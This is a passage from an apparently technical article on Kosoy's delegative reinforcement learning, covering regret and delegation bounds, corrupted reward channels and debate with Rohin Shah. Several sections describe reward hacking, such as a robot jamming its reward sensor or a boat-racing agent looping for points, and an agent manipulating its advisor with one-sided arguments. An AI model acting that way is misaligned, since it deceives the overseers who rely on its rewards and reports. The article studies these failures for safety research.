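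In a variant of the example, the agent has only a and c, and c still earns a safe 0.5. Under the "a-pays" hypothesis, a earns 1, and the advisor takes it 1% of the time. Under the "a-traps" hypothesis, a leads to a trap, and the advisor always takes c. If a-traps is true, then whenever the agent draws a-pays, it delegates and sees the advisor take c, which multiplies the odds of a-pays by 0.99. The odds never reach zero, so without a threshold the agent would keep drawing a-pays, ever more rarely, and would never completely stop delegating. With a threshold of η = 0.001, it discards a-pays after 688 delegations and stops delegating.

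The threshold also lets the agent take what Kosoy calls calculated risks. Suppose the agent also has an instrument and sees ten readings, each twice as likely under a-pays as under a-traps. If it started with even odds and has no other evidence, the probability of a-traps is now 1 in 1,025, which is below 0.001, so the agent discards a-traps and takes a without delegating. Without the threshold, it would keep delegating whenever it drew a-pays until it saw the advisor take a, which would need 100 delegations on average if a-pays is true. With a long list of hypotheses, such remote doubts could arise in many different states, and the agent would have to resolve each one by delegating.

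The risk is that the agent discards the true hypothesis. If a-traps is true and the readings were a coincidence, the agent enters the trap. If a-pays is true, there is about a 0.1% chance that the advisor takes c 688 times in a row, after which the agent discards a-pays and settles for 0.5 per step forever. Kosoy shows that the overall risk is at most η(N − 1). Each time the agent discards something, the chance that it discards the true hypothesis is at most η, and there can be at most N − 1 such occasions before nothing is left. With ten hypotheses and η = 0.001, the bound is 0.9%. It applies to the average risk over the agent's prior, so the risk can be higher if one particular hypothesis is true.

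Once the algorithm has discarded the true hypothesis, its safety check no longer guarantees safety, because an action can pass under every remaining hypothesis and still be fatal. The agent might even observe something that all the remaining hypotheses rule out, which makes the update divide by zero. Kosoy allows the algorithm to do anything at that point, such as going back to equal probabilities. The choice doesn't affect the proof, which has already counted the case as a loss. In a real agent, though, delegating every later step would be more sensible, since an observation that its beliefs rule out is a clear sign that they are wrong.

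Discarding is also necessary for the proof that delegation becomes rare. When the agent delegates because a proposal failed, the drawn hypothesis gives the advisor a probability above ε of taking the proposed action, and at least one other hypothesis gives zero. Each of the two has a probability of at least η, since the agent would otherwise have discarded it. The advisor's choice therefore reduces the agent's uncertainty, in expectation, by at least some minimum amount. The agent starts with finite uncertainty about N hypotheses, so the expected number of delegations is finite. If the agent kept hypotheses no matter how improbable they became, this minimum would not exist.

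The 2017 version of the algorithm, in Kosoy's "merely sane advisor" post, also discarded any drawn hypothesis that recommended an action that its delegation routine rejected as unsafe. In the 2019 version, the agent delegates when a proposal fails the check, but it keeps the hypothesis until the evidence pushes its probability below η.

Shah doubted that ignorance of traps is the main danger, and worried more about a system that works against people and takes an irreversible action on purpose. Kosoy replied that most such cases still result from ignorance, and gave the example of a malign hypothesis, which predicts everything correctly until a critical moment and then makes predictions that would lead the agent into a catastrophic action. At that moment the remaining hypotheses disagree, so the agent delegates, and the advisor's choice counts against the malign hypothesis. This works only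 if the true hypothesis is on the list and still above η at that point.

### Why the settings depend on the horizon

Kosoy's algorithm must be given its horizon in advance (it is not "anytime") because the right values of η and T depend on the discount factor γ. In the proof, as γ approaches 1, η shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Leaving out constant factors, an effective horizon of 10,000 steps gives η = 0.1 and T = 10, and a horizon of 100 million steps gives η = 0.01 and T = 100. The constants depend on the number of hypotheses, the number of actions, ε and the reward lost to temporary mistakes. An agent with a longer horizon therefore needs more evidence before it dismisses a danger, and it follows each drawn hypothesis for longer.

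If η stayed fixed, the bound on the chance of discarding the true hypothesis would stay fixed too. An agent that discards it can lose a constant share of all later reward, so the theorem would no longer show that average regret goes to zero. T has to grow because the proof allows for a temporary loss at the end of every interval, and these losses become negligible per step only if the intervals get longer.

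This problem looks manageable when there are no traps. Xu and colleagues find that regret per step vanishes if their agent increases γ over time, but not if it keeps γ fixed. Kosoy's 2018 post *Dimensional regret without resets*, which also assumes no traps, suggests that an anytime policy is probably possible if the interval length changes during the run.

The doubling trick is a general method for making an algorithm anytime. *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018) describes it as running the algorithm with a short horizon, then repeatedly restarting it from scratch with a longer one, typically twice as long. In a bandit, mistakes made during the short early runs do no lasting harm. With traps, a restart erases what the agent has learned but leaves it in whatever state it has reached. The early runs also have the highest η and so the weakest protection. If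 the agent has a 1% chance of entering a zero-reward trap during the first run, it loses about 1% of the achievable reward on average, no matter how well it avoids traps later. Kosoy's reply to Tom implies that any single policy meant for all horizons has the same difficulty. Such a policy could not take any calculated risk that might be fatal.

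## The 2019 regret and delegation bounds

Theorem 1 of Kosoy's 2019 paper bounds this algorithm's regret and the number of times it delegates, for any choice of η and T. Corollary 1 sets η and T to suit the horizon. Ignoring constants, an agent with an effective horizon of n = 1/(1 − γ) steps has a scaled regret of order n^(−1/4) and, with high probability, delegates about n^(1/4) times. If the horizon becomes sixteen times longer, scaled regret halves and the number of delegations doubles, so the agent delegates on an eighth as large a share of steps. Unscaled regret is of order n^(3/4), the same rate Kosoy proved in 2017 for a merely sane advisor.

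### The theorem and its symbols

The agent has N ≥ 2 hypotheses and |A| actions, and the advisor is ε-sane under every hypothesis. The discount factor γ must be high enough that, under every hypothesis, the actions that are best in the long run are already best at γ. For example, suppose an investment takes 1,000 unrewarded steps and then raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.51 per step. It is worth making only if the effective horizon is longer than about 50,000 steps, so if any hypothesis includes this choice, γ must be high enough to give a horizon that long.

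The bound also depends on how much reward a temporary mistake can lose. Let V(s, γ) be the highest scaled value that any policy can achieve from state s. The value sensitivity τ of a hypothesis is the fastest rate at which V(s, θ) changes with the discount factor θ, over all states s and all θ between γ and 1. If the agent is ten unrewarded steps away from a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, V is θ¹⁰, whose rate of change is 10θ⁹, so τ is 10. Kosoy interprets τ as the loss from a non-fatal error, which is at most about (1 − γ)τ in scaled value, or τ units of ordinary reward. A trap that gives no reward forever has a value of zero at every discount factor, so it adds nothing to τ.

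Let τ̄ be the average of τ over the N hypotheses, and let ln be the natural logarithm. Theorem 1 states that there is a policy for which

average regret ≤ C · [ηN + τ̄/T + √((1 − γ)T · ln N / η) + ((1 − γ)T · ln N / η²) · (1/ε + |A|)]

Here η is the probability below which the agent discards a hypothesis, and T is the number of steps between draws. Regret is measured against the best policy for the true environment and averaged over the N hypotheses, taking each in turn as the true one. The constant C is the same for every environment, but the theorem doesn't give its value.

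For any whole number K, the same policy satisfies

average probability of more than K delegations ≤ C · [ηN + (ln N / (Kη)) · (1/ε + |A|)]

This bound covers the agent's entire infinite run, including everything after the effective horizon. A larger K shrinks only the second term. The ηN term remains because it accounts for runs in which the agent discards the true hypothesis, and the proof puts no limit on delegation in those runs. The bound therefore holds only with high probability, and it doesn't guarantee that the expected number of delegations is finite.

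Corollary 1 replaces the averages with a guarantee for each hypothesis. If the average of N non-negative numbers is x, none of them can be larger than Nx, so this costs one extra factor of N. With suitable η and T, and γ close enough to 1, the regret under every hypothesis is below

C · Ξ · (1 − γ)^(1/4), where Ξ = (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (τ̄ + 1))^(1/4)

and the probability of more than K delegations is at most

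C · [Ξ · (1 − γ)^(1/4) + (1/K) · (N⁶ · (ln N)³ · (1/ε + |A|)³ / (1 − γ))^(1/4)]

### Four costs and two settings

Each term in the regret bound has its own cause.

| Cost | Term | Cause | Effect of a smaller η | Effect of a larger T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding | ηN | The agent may discard the true hypothesis | Falls | None |
| Switching | τ̄/T | A new draw may interrupt a plan | None | Falls |
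| Wrong draws | √((1 − γ)T · ln N / η) | The agent follows policies for wrong hypotheses | Rises | Rises |
| Delegation | ((1 − γ)T · ln N / η²) · (1/ε + |A|) | The advisor may act less well than the best policy | Rises | Rises |

The exponent 1/4 comes from balancing four terms in the bound. Suppose η shrinks as (1 − γ)^a and T grows as (1 − γ)^(−b). The discarding term then shrinks with exponent a, the switching term with b, the term for wrong draws with (1 − a − b)/2, and the delegation term with 1 − 2a − b. The smallest exponent determines the overall rate. If a and b are both 1/4, all four exponents are 1/4. This bound can't give a faster rate, because that would require a and b both above 1/4, which would push 1 − 2a − b below 1/4.

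A designer could also accept more regret in exchange for fewer delegations. The number of delegations grows in proportion to 1/η, so setting a = 1/8 would reduce it from order n^(1/4) to order n^(1/8). The regret from discarding would then fall only as n^(−1/8).

### Why the agent runs out of things to ask

The proof begins with an imaginary version of the problem in which a signal reveals the true hypothesis to the agent if that hypothesis's probability ever drops below η. If no signal arrives, the agent can infer that every hypothesis with probability below η is false, so setting their probabilities to zero is a correct application of Bayes' rule. In this version, the agent never rules out the true hypothesis, and every hypothesis it still considers has a probability of at least η.

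The switching cost is at most about 2τ/T. In the imaginary setting, the advisor's actions and the actions that pass the agent's check are all free of traps, so the expected long-run value of the agent's state never falls, and any loss by the end of an interval is temporary. This loss is at most about 2τ(1 − γ) per interval, and roughly 1/((1 − γ)T) intervals fall within the effective horizon.

The limit on delegation comes from information theory, which measures uncertainty by entropy. If an agent gives N hypotheses equal probability, the entropy of its beliefs is ln N, or about 2.3 for ten hypotheses.

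Whenever a proposed action fails the check, the drawn hypothesis gives the advisor a probability above ε of taking it, and another hypothesis gives zero. The agent's overall forecast is the average of all its hypotheses' predictions. If this forecast is near ε or higher, it is clearly different from zero, and if it is far below ε, it is clearly different from what the drawn hypothesis predicts. So at least one hypothesis with probability η or more disagrees noticeably with the forecast, and the advisor's choice is evidence for or against it. Kosoy shows that, provided ε is below 1/|A|, the expected fall in entropy is at least

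η · ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1))

For small ε this is about 0.37ηε. The same minimum holds when the agent delegates because it has discarded the drawn hypothesis and no action passes. Total entropy can fall by at most ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most ln N divided by this minimum, a bound of order ln N/(ηε). If ε is 1/|A| or more, the proof replaces it with a smaller value, so the theorem contains 1/ε + |A| instead of 1/ε.

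In the earlier example with hypotheses H1 and H2, the expected number of delegations can be calculated exactly. The starting entropy is ln 2, or 0.693. Each delegation has a 0.2 chance of removing all of this entropy, so it removes 0.139 on average. Dividing 0.693 by 0.139 gives the expected five delegations.

The proof converts the number of delegations into lost reward crudely. It compares the agent with one that follows the true hypothesis from the start of an interval but still delegates when an action fails the check. It assumes that a single delegation could lose the whole interval's reward, about (1 − γ)T in scaled units. The real agent may draw the true hypothesis with a probability as low as η, so the comparison agent might delegate up to 1/η times as often. Multiplying the number of delegations by these two factors gives the bound on reward lost to delegation, which has η² in the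 denominator.

A similar argument limits the cost of wrong draws. Suppose drawing the true hypothesis for the next interval, instead of drawing from the agent's current beliefs, would raise its expected average reward by d. This is possible only if the hypotheses predict different rewards, so the rewards the agent receives are informative. Kosoy proves that the interval then lowers entropy by at least 2ηd² on average. With η = 0.001 and d = 0.1, this is 0.00002, so an agent with ten hypotheses can expect at most about 115,000 such intervals. The cost of wrong draws contains a square root because the information depends on the square of the loss.

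Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy had already used this kind of argument for bandits. *Entropic regret I*, a follow-up to the work on delegation, credits them but says that, to its author's knowledge, nobody had applied the technique to reinforcement learning before.

The last step removes the imaginary signal. The real agent behaves exactly like the imaginary one unless it discards the true hypothesis, which happens with an average probability of at most η(N − 1). Utility lies between 0 and 1, so this mistake can lower utility by at most 1, and adding a term of order ηN to the regret bound accounts for the expected loss. The argument depends on realizability, because otherwise there is no true hypothesis for the signal to reveal.

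### A numerical case

Suppose there are N = 10 hypotheses and five actions, the advisor is 0.1-sane, the average value sensitivity is 10, and the unknown constant C is 1. Then

Ξ⁴ = 10⁶ × 2.303 × (10 + 5) × (10 + 1) ≈ 3.8 × 10⁸

and Ξ is about 140. To guarantee a scaled regret below 0.1, the effective horizon must be at least

(Ξ/0.1)⁴ = 3.8 × 10⁸ × 10⁴ = 3.8 × 10¹² steps

A machine making a thousand decisions per second would take about 120 years to complete that many. At horizons shorter than 380 million steps, the corollary's regret bound is above 1, which is uninformative because scaled regret can never exceed 1.

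At the horizon of 3.8 × 10¹² steps, the part of the delegation bound that depends on K is

(1/K) × (10⁶ × 2.303³ × 15³ × 3.8 × 10¹²)^(1/4) ≈ 629,000/K

This part of the bound falls to 0.1 when K is about 6.3 million, or one delegation per 600,000 steps of the effective horizon. The other part, Ξ(1 − γ)^(1/4), is also 0.1, so the probability of more than K delegations is at most 0.2.

The corollary's settings here are η = 0.001 and T = 1,100. Putting them into Theorem 1, also with C = 1, gives regret of 0.010 from discarding, 0.009 from switching, 0.0008 from wrong draws and 0.010 from delegation. The total is 0.03 on average, and therefore up to 0.3 under a particular hypothesis, which is three times what the corollary gives. The two results are consistent because the corollary has its own constant C, which absorbs the difference. But the required horizon grows with the fourth power of that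 constant, so a factor of three in regret means a horizon about 80 times as long. The figure of 3.8 × 10¹² steps therefore illustrates how the formula behaves and is not an exact requirement.

The delegation figure is more reliable because the proof gives an explicit constant for it. With these values, each delegation in the imaginary setting lowers entropy by at least 0.000038 on average, so the expected number of delegations is at most 2.303/0.000038, or about 60,600. Under any one hypothesis, it is at most ten times that. The chance of exceeding 6.3 million delegations is therefore at most about 10%, plus up to 9% for the risk that the real agent discards the true hypothesis, which brings the total close to the corollary's 20%.

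These are all upper bounds and do not predict performance. In the a-pays and a-traps variant described earlier, with η = 0.001, the agent never delegates more than 688 times. The general formula bounds the expected number of delegations for the same problem at about 188,000, because it must also hold for much less convenient sets of hypotheses.

The number of hypotheses, N, has the largest effect on the required horizon. Doubling N from 10 to 20 makes the horizon 83 times longer, and a thousand hypotheses would require about 10²⁵ steps. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 makes it only seven times longer. Much of the horizon's length comes from guaranteeing low regret under every hypothesis. If low regret on average over the ten hypotheses were sufficient, 380 million steps would be enough.

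### What changed from the earlier explicit bound

Kosoy had derived an explicit regret bound before the 2019 paper, in terms of the number of hypotheses, the advisor's probability of taking the best action, and the loss from temporary mistakes. The earlier formula has a sum over hypotheses where the 2019 formula has an average, but the two are the same if we write the sum as N times the average.

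The paper's main addition is the delegation bound. The earlier work bounded the number of delegations in its proof but didn't present the bound as a result. The paper also states the theorem for any η and T before choosing values for them, which shows the trade-off in choosing them.

The 2019 theorem covers less than the earlier bound in one respect, because it leaves out corrupt states, in which the reward signal or the advisor can no longer be trusted. In the earlier bound, each hypothesis had its own set of corrupt states, the advisor had to avoid entering them, and the hypotheses only needed to agree about rewards outside them. The 2019 theorem instead gives the agent a single known reward function.

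The earlier work also related value sensitivity to a more familiar property, the speed at which an environment settles into a stable pattern under the best policy. Suppose the distance from that pattern after n steps is at most F · λⁿ, and the pattern may repeat in cycles of up to P steps. Then τ is at most F(1 + λ)/(1 − λ) + P. With F = 1, λ = 0.9 and no cycles (P = 1), the bound is 20. The 2019 paper mentions this formula only briefly.

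A short post, *Improved regret bound for DRL*, tries to strengthen the explicit bound using an inequality from Russo and Van Roy. In the argument about wrong draws, it replaces the minimum information of 2ηd² with 2d²/N. Since η is below 1/N, the new minimum is always larger, and in the numerical case it is 100 times larger. The wrong-draw term falls from about 0.0008 to 0.00008, but the other three terms are each about 0.01, so the total hardly changes.

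The post's bound is no better than the average version of the 2019 bound in its dependence on N or value sensitivity, although the post says that its bound depends better on N and worse on value sensitivity. Both bounds contain the factor N^(1/2), but the post has (ln N)^(1/3) · (τ̄ + 1)^(1/3) where the 2019 bound has the same quantities to the power 1/4. With all constants set to 1, the post's bound is about 31% higher in the numerical case. The post points out that the two versions of the algorithm differ only in η and T, so a designer can use whichever settings give the lower bound.

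### Long lists of hypotheses

A finite list of equally probable hypotheses is a severe restriction. *Entropic regret I* contrasts it with the usual practice in reinforcement learning, which considers every possible transition rule on a fixed set of states and therefore has uncountably many hypotheses. The paper describes an extension to countably infinite lists as relatively simple. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* also says that theorems for finite lists have counterparts for countable ones, in which regret would depend on the prior probability of the true environment, but it omits the details.

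A bound that grows as a power of N can be too large to be useful even when the list is finite. *Entropic regret I* gives the example of cellular automata, which are grids of cells where one local rule determines every cell's next state. Suppose each cell has two possible states, and the rule depends on the cell itself, its four neighbours and which of five actions the agent took. The rule then covers 160 situations with two possible outcomes each, so there are 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, possible rules. The factor N⁶ in the bound is about 10²⁸⁹. Yet the agent's initial entropy is only 111, and what it learns about one part of the grid applies everywhere else.

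*Entropic regret I* therefore replaces the count of hypotheses with the entropy of the prior and the "prediction dimension", which is the largest number of observations that can each settle something the earlier ones left open. This dimension is at most 192 for these automata, regardless of the grid's size, even if the reward rule is also unknown. The regret bound covers only environments that are deterministic, fully observed and free of traps. The post presents it as a first step toward a similar bound for delegation.

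*Dimensional regret without resets* uses a different approach, adopted after attempts to extend that result to random environments gave weaker rates. It covers some infinite sets of hypotheses and achieves a scaled regret of order √(1 − γ), up to a logarithmic factor. At a horizon of 3.8 × 10¹² steps, √(1 − γ) is about 0.0000005, while (1 − γ)^(1/4) is about 0.0007. But this result also assumes no traps, and delegation appears only as a goal for later work.

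Adding an advisor to this proof may not be easy. The post assumes that every state has the same long-run value, so the agent can't lose long-run value even by bad luck. It notes that with delegation, a stronger assumption of this kind would require more of the advisor. For example, an ε-sane advisor may treat a patient even if every treatment is equally risky, but an advisor who had to prevent any loss of long-run value could not treat that patient.

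Kosoy's later master's thesis analyses regret for a generalization of linear bandits that uses sets of probability distributions in place of single ones. It addresses a different kind of uncertainty and does not sharpen the 2019 theorem.

### Hidden states, lower bounds and computation

The theorem assumes that the agent always sees the full state of the environment, but a doctor or a robot usually sees only part of it. The earlier explicit bound allowed the agent to receive observations instead of states, but each hypothesis had to include a rule for working out the current state from the history, so an agent that knew the true hypothesis would always know the state. Neither version covers an environment where part of the state stays hidden even from an agent that knows the true hypothesis.

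Kosoy's paper also gives no matching lower bound, so it doesn't show whether a better algorithm could improve on the exponent 1/4. A simple argument shows that no guarantee of this kind can have an exponent above 1/2. If two slot machines' average payouts differ by √(1 − γ) and the advisor chooses between them at random, telling which is better takes on the order of 1/(1 − γ) pulls. That is the whole effective horizon, so any learner may lose a scaled reward of order √(1 − γ). This argument doesn't settle whether an exponent between 1/4 and 1/2 is possible.

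The gap may be even wider for delegation. An advisor who takes the best action only with a probability near ε must usually act about 1/ε times before revealing it, so some dependence on ε is unavoidable. The bound also grows with the horizon, because η shrinks as the horizon grows, but it is less clear that this growth is necessary. In the example with H1 and H2, the agent needs five delegations on average at any horizon.

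The regret bound also doesn't account for computing time. Going through every hypothesis on each step is easy with ten hypotheses and small environments, but impossible with the 10⁴⁸ cellular automata. A better regret bound wouldn't help unless the agent could also represent its beliefs without listing every hypothesis. Kosoy expects that bounds in terms of the number of states and actions are possible and leaves them for future work.

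## Corrupted rewards and corrupted states

The 2019 theorem assumes that the agent's reward function is correct in every state. In practice, an agent's rewards come from a sensor, a program or a person, and any of these can fail or come under the agent's influence. An agent that maximises the measured reward may then seek out states where the measurement is wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They also cite a real case in which an agent playing a boat-racing game circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race.

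Kosoy's 2017 work treats corrupt states as traps, so that the advisor's behaviour can steer the agent away from them. In a corrupt state, the reward signal, the agent's input or the advisor is no longer reliable.

### Why the readings cannot settle the matter

Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function to an ordinary MDP. In each state, it turns the true reward into the reward the agent observes. In the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is, and in a normal room it changes nothing. Regret counts only true reward. Random noise averages out over many readings, but corruption is harder to deal with because every reading in the shower would be 1.

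If any corruption function is possible, no agent can do well. Every possible world then has a mirror world in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and a different corruption function keeps every reading the same. The agent must behave identically in both, so its true rewards over t steps add up to t across the two worlds. Any policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst policy. This resembles the two-world example, except that here the agent can never learn from experience which world it is in. A robot that leaves the shower to bake cakes is no safer than one that stays, because the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one.

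Limiting the corruption does not solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues describe a set of worlds in which at most two states are corrupt, the agent can move freely between states, and most states are fairly rewarding. Suppose ten states might be corrupt, with true rewards between 0.1 and 1. After visiting them all, a Bayesian agent settles on the state that looks best given the rewards it observed. But another possible world produces the same observations, and in that world the chosen state is worth 0.1 and a different one is worth 1. The agent then gets 0.9 less than it could have on every step. For almost any prior, this happens even if the agent knows about corruption and tries to maximise the true reward.

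The agent in this example observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no other evidence to contradict a corrupt reading. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent can do better if it can also learn about a state's reward from other states, which they call decoupled feedback. If at most q states are corrupt and the agent can check each state's reward from more than 2q states, a majority vote identifies the true reward. Watching a supervisor provides similar information because the supervisor's choice reflects the value of the states each action leads to.

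In their proof, the agent collects this feedback by wandering at random, including through corrupt states. This is acceptable only because they assume the agent can always leave those states. If corruption is permanent, the agent needs the information before it enters a corrupt state, and an advisor can provide it.

### Corrupt states as traps

In the "merely sane advisor" post, Kosoy lets each hypothesis specify which states are uncorrupt. The starting state must be one of them. The advisor is locally ε-sane if it is ε-sane in every uncorrupt state, in the looser 2017 sense that asks only for a nearly optimal action, and if two further conditions hold there:

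(i) no action that the advisor might take can lead to a corrupt state;

(ii) some action that is nearly optimal, by a slightly stricter standard, is certain to lead to an uncorrupt state.

The advisor may do anything in corrupt states. Clause (ii) requires the environment to let the agent stay uncorrupt while losing almost no reward. The hypotheses need to agree about rewards only outside corrupt states, so the agent can trust the reward signal as long as it avoids corruption.

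The agent replaces all the corrupt states in each hypothesis with a single state that has zero reward and no exit, then runs posterior sampling with delegation as before. Clause (ii) ensures that this replacement hardly lowers the value of the best policy. The advisor never enters the new state, so it counts as ε-sane in the modified environment and the earlier theorem applies. Scaled regret is again of order (1 − γ)^(1/4). For a countably infinite list of hypotheses, Kosoy shows that regret still goes to zero but gives no rate.

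MIRI says that, given certain assumptions, delegation ensures that nobody will ever tamper with the agent's reward or advice channel. MIRI mentions as a special case that the advisor cannot lead the agent into a corrupt state, but this is one of the assumptions, since it restates clause (i). "Ever" is also a little too strong, because the agent is certain to stay out of corrupt states only while it keeps the true hypothesis, which it has a small chance of discarding.

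An agent that entered a corrupt state would not notice. In the modified hypotheses, a special signal accompanies the move into the zero-reward state, but a broken sensor sends no such signal. The agent would instead see an ordinary reading that is impossible under the true hypothesis, and would reject that hypothesis.

### A sensor with a switch

Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 0.4 per step by sweeping. It also has a switch it has never used, and it considers two hypotheses about the switch equally likely. Under "motor", the switch permanently starts a stronger motor and the robot gets a reward of 1 per step. Under "jam", the switch permanently jams the reward sensor at 1 while the floor stays dirty, so the true reward is 0. On each delegated step, the advisor flips the switch with probability 0.1 under "motor" and never flips it under "jam".

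An agent that maximises the reading flips the switch at once. So does a Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward, because it expects 0.5 from the switch and 0.4 from sweeping. Afterwards the sensor reads 1 under either hypothesis, so the Bayesian agent assigns 50% to each forever. Unlike the agents in the earlier examples, it never finds out whether it has entered a trap.

The delegating agent learns from the advisor instead. When it draws "jam", it sweeps, which the advisor might do under both hypotheses. When it draws "motor", it proposes flipping the switch. The proposal fails the check because the advisor never flips the switch under "jam", so the agent delegates. Each time the advisor then sweeps, the odds of "motor" fall by a tenth. With a threshold of η = 0.01, the agent discards "motor" after 44 such sweeps and never touches the switch. If the advisor flips the switch even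 once, the motor starts and the agent rules out "jam".

If using the switch were the best action, a sane advisor would use it with probability above ε. An advisor who never uses it therefore gives the agent evidence that another action is better. The agent doesn't need to understand how the sensor works or recognise tampering.

This inference can go wrong harmlessly. If "motor" is true, there is about a 1% chance that the advisor sweeps 44 times in a row, and the agent then gives up 0.6 per step. An advisor who avoids the switch out of habit would produce the same result every time. In the discussion under *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Kosoy suggests weakening the condition so that the advisor only has to take some "good enough" action with positive probability. The theorem would then compare the agent with the best policy that uses only good enough actions, and the robot's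 sweeping might count as a success.

### When the advisor misses the tampering

The more serious failure occurs when the advisor doesn't know that the switch jams the sensor. Suppose "jam" is true, the agent's hypotheses are as before, and the advisor flips the switch on 1% of delegated steps because it thinks this is routine maintenance. Over 44 delegations, the advisor has about a 36% chance of jamming the sensor. If it does, the agent becomes certain that the motor is running, and every later reading is consistent with that belief. The agent did nothing dangerous itself, but it delegated because it was unsure about the switch, and each delegation gave the advisor another chance to make the mistake.

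Gradual tampering is even harder to fit into the model, because the definition divides states sharply into corrupt and uncorrupt. Suppose someone can recalibrate the sensor in steps that each raise its readings by 0.005, too little for the advisor to notice. If a state counts as corrupt once the readings are 0.1 too high, clause (i) forbids the advisor to make the twentieth adjustment, but the advisor can't tell it from the nineteenth and so can't satisfy the clause. An agent that has learned that the advisor makes small adjustments could then make a hundred in a row, raising the readings by 0.5, which the advisor might never have done. The same can happen to the advisor's judgement if each conversation with the agent shifts it slightly and the altered advisor then approves the next shift.

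Kosoy conceded this point in a 2019 discussion with Rohin Shah. If corruption comes in degrees and the advisor avoids most but not all of it, Kosoy wrote, the current model is "extremely simplified", though still progress. Kosoy pointed to the earlier setting of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for a model of continuous corruption, and repeated the proposal to keep the agent's policy close to the advisor's. The idea comes from quantilizers, agents that choose at random among the better actions of some trusted source instead of always taking the best one. One way to do this is to limit how many times more likely any course of events can be under the agent's policy than under the advisor's. If the limit is 5 and the advisor working alone would have a 1% chance of corrupting the sensor, the agent would have at most a 5% chance. Kosoy expects this approach to cover gradual drift too,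 but has not proved a theorem for it in this setting.

Such a limit protects people only if the agent knows the advisor's policy accurately. An agent that estimates the policy from observation might give a 2% probability to something the advisor would never do, and a limit of 5 would then let the agent do it 10% of the time. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) studied a related constraint that developers use for language models, which penalises an agent for departing from a trusted policy. They show that the constraint no longer reliably controls an advanced agent if a Bayesian predictive model stands in for the trusted policy. Their result does not refute Kosoy's proposal, because their constraint limits the average departure and Kosoy's would limit the largest one. But Kosoy's agent also has to learn its advisor's policy by observation, and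 a proof would have to deal with errors in what it learns.

### Shah's doubts about boundaries and traps

Shah's discussion with Kosoy began with a worry about the "Cartesian boundary", the assumption that the agent stands outside its environment and the two affect each other only through actions and observations. A real program runs on a computer inside the environment, and some actions could alter the program. Shah allowed that the agent might still avoid such events if the advisor knows about them, because researchers could model them as traps. Kosoy agreed, arguing that the boundary is part of the agent's definition, so an event that breaks it destroys the agent, which is irreversible from the agent's point of view. Kosoy also discusses the agent's death in an April 2019 essay on imperceptible rewards, which are rewards that the agent can't observe directly. MIRI likewise says that protection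 from traps extends to harmful self-modification.

This answer is consistent, but it relies on the advisor to recognise what would end the agent. That is easy for a crash but harder for an update that leaves the program running with slightly different goals, which a person might approve without realising that it counts as the end of the agent.

Shah doubted that ignorance of traps is the main danger, and Kosoy cited corrupt states as well as malign hypotheses in reply. An agent that hacks its own reward channel seems to act against its designers on purpose, but it can also be described as not knowing the true model of corruption, which would tell it that the high readings are worthless. On this view, reward hacking is a mistake about the environment that the advisor can correct.

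Shah objected that an agent with a fixed reward function can't learn a different one, and that a guarantee is not much progress if the advisor must never explore anywhere reward hacking could occur. Kosoy answered that the algorithm only has to replace the corrupt states in each hypothesis, and asked whether anyone should explore a state in which something has scrambled a person's brain so that they give high rewards. Shah agreed that nobody should, but restated his objection, saying that the agent needs the right hypotheses to begin with and that finding them seemed to be the main difficulty.

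Kosoy thought this was no harder than giving the agent general intelligence, because a system capable enough to cause or prevent a global disaster must already model the world, including its people, in detail. Modelling the advisor would then add little difficulty. Shah expected many more hypotheses to produce capable behaviour than to produce behaviour that is both capable and safe. He also didn't expect real systems to have an explicit prior.

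The definition partly supports Kosoy. As long as clause (i) holds, an agent that correctly predicts which actions the advisor might take can avoid corrupt states without knowing where they are. It can test those predictions against what the advisor does, which it can't do with a theory about the true reward in a corrupt state. But good predictions don't help if clause (i) is false. In Shah's example, an agent rewarded for making paperclips builds a complicated gadget that the advisor does not recognise as a self-replicating robot. Kosoy replied, as with the nuclear reactor, that the agent would first have to explain its plan in the advisor's diary, but admitted that this is not enough protection against manipulation, because the agent could write down every argument for a plan and none against it.

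### Catastrophes that the advisor cannot stop

Local sanity still excludes an advisor who can't stop a coming disaster. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (November 2017) relaxes this requirement by dividing uncorrupt states into "dangerous" ones, where a catastrophe is impending, and "safe" ones, where the danger is over.

In dangerous states, the advisor may now hesitate and may make a serious mistake with probability up to δ per step. The environment may cause a catastrophe at a similar rate. The advisor must still take the right action with probability above ε in every dangerous state. In safe states, the old conditions apply in full. Kosoy considers this reasonably realistic. It requires only that the agent can bring about some state of the world that the advisor would endorse and in which the advisor could prevent any catastrophe that threatens. That state need not contain the original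 agent, which may have created successors and destroyed itself.

Let m be the average number of steps that the best policy needs to reach safety. If m is much smaller than the horizon and the average time between catastrophes is too, the agent's scaled regret is at most of order

δ · m^(1/4) / (1 − γ)^(3/4)

The formula comes from an adapted version of the earlier bound, which limits the agent's regret to about (m(1 − γ))^(1/4) if no catastrophe occurs. Dividing this by 1 − γ gives the number of extra steps the agent might spend in danger, each with a chance δ of catastrophe. With a horizon of a trillion steps and m = 100, the agent might spend about 3.2 billion extra steps in danger. To keep the bound at 0.1, ignoring constants, δ must be at most about one in 32 billion. Even at that rate, a catastrophe would be almost certain if nobody acted, since about 32 would be expected over the horizon.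 The theorem therefore covers dangers that leave the agent a very long time to learn, but not emergencies.

The post's example works like a combination lock. To end the danger, someone must enter the right code of n binary digits and confirm it, but confirming a wrong code causes a catastrophe. The advisor doesn't know the code and adds and deletes digits at random, but can recognise the right code once it is complete. The advisor then confirms it with probability ε, and confirms a wrong code only with probability δ. With n = 30, the advisor alone would need roughly a billion steps to find the code. The example sets δ at n^(−5), or about one in 24 million, so a catastrophe would almost certainly come first. The agent can instead enter a likely code directly, delegate the last step, and see whether the advisor confirms it. Kosoy compares this with the "approval-directed agent" of alignment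 researcher Paul Christiano, in which the advisor approves or rejects a complete plan.

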